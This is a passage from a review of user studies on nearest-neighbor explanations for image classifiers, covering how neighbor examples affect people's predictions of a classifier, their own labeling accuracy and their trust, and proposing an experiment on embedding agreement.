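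Chen's results may differ from those of the bird studies because the neighbors gave people different information. In the 2022 study, every neighbor came from the predicted species, so none could contradict the label. Chen's neighbors could have any true answer, so people could see where the model had failed on similar cases. A bird classifier could also show the nearest photographs of any species, each with its true label and the classifier's prediction. These photographs would have to be ones the classifier hadn't been trained on, because a classifier makes very few mistakes on its training data.

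### Predicting the classifier and changing one's own mind

People can accept or reject labels without understanding the classifier, since someone who knows birds can check the species themselves. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested understanding more directly by asking people to predict a classifier's answers. The classifier labeled photographs as about baseball or not, and most of the photographs that weren't about baseball showed other sports. On every trial, each of the 149 participants gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's, and then saw the classifier's actual answer.

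Each person saw three blocks of 20 photographs. One group saw only the photographs. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw four neighbors of each photograph. These neighbors came from a two-dimensional map of the images, but the classifier used 4,096 numbers for each image, so the neighbors were only a rough guide to which images the classifier treated as similar.

| | Photographs only | With neighbors from block 2 |
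|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, block 1 | 12.0 of 20 | 12.3 of 20 |
| Correct predictions, block 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Correct predictions, block 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

By the last block, neighbors had improved people's predictions by 1.5 photographs out of 20, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the classifier classified 14 photographs correctly in every block, so the group with neighbors barely beat the score of 14 that someone would get by always predicting that the classifier would be right.

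People seem to have treated each neighbor as a vote for its class. Their predictions improved most when most of a photograph's neighbors belonged to the class the classifier chose, and got worse when few did. Glasgow and colleagues attribute this to the neighbors' similarity to the photograph, but they measured whether the classes matched, not how alike the pictures looked.

The neighbors also changed people's own answers. The group that saw them labeled 98.9% of the photographs correctly beforehand, then 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, when neighbors were shown. The other group stayed at about 98%. On two photographs, accuracy fell to 73% and 56%, compared with 99% for people who saw no neighbors. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows baseball, so this is evidence that neighbors can lead people to mislabel photographs they would otherwise label correctly.

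In an accept-or-reject task, the same shift would look like over-reliance if the neighbors supported the wrong label. Neighbors chosen only from the predicted class would do this whenever the prediction was wrong. Glasgow et al. didn't choose neighbors that way, and many of theirs belonged to a different class from the photograph.

Seeing neighbors did not make people overconfident. On average, people who saw them were slightly less confident when predicting the classifier's answer (4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.89 without neighbors), even though their predictions were more accurate. They also wrote more about the classifier and less about details of the photograph, such as equipment and uniforms. Some were apparently looking for a pattern in what the classifier grouped together, which neighbor-based explanations are meant to encourage.

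Other research suggests that how examples are displayed also affects trust. *How do visual explanations foster end users' appropriate trust in machine learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested several displays of example-based explanations in person with 33 people. Every display increased trust in the classifier, and people who used the explanations made much better decisions than people alone or the classifier alone. But explanations that were hard to understand could also lead to misplaced trust. The visual form of the examples and feedback on performance strongly affected trust, while spatial layout affected it moderately.

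### Varying agreement and correctness together

These five experiments varied which examples people saw, how the examples appeared, or whether there were any. None varied how closely an embedding agrees with people or varied perceived similarity on purpose. The two bird studies and Chen's study separated right predictions from wrong ones, but none of the three tested both kinds of prediction at high and low agreement.

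Some of the changes probably affected perceived similarity as a side effect. In the 2022 bird study, the five nearest neighbors were less varied, as measured by LPIPS, than the re-ranked neighbors shown with boxes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the nearest neighbors fooled people because they resembled the whole input photograph whether or not the label was right. This fits the finding that people accepted fewer wrong labels with re-ranked neighbors, even without boxes. But people also accepted fewer right labels, and nobody rated how similar the neighbors looked.

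Ford and Keane's result with typical but less similar examples supports the same conclusion. But typical examples may also show more clearly what a class should look like, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of similarity either.

The two-embedding comparison proposed earlier could fill this gap if both groups of viewers judged the same right and wrong predictions from one classifier. Both sets of neighbors should come from the same classes, because the *PCNN* experiment shows how much the choice of classes affects acceptance. If the neighbors also vote on the label, changing the embedding can change the label, so researchers would have to use images that get the same label with both embeddings.

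The neighbors would be helping people judge the predictions if closer agreement raised people's sensitivity. If people accepted more labels, both right and wrong, with no change in sensitivity, closer agreement would only be making the explanations more persuasive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity as large as the one in the *PCNN* experiment, researchers would need about 160 people judging 30 labels each, again treating every response as independent.
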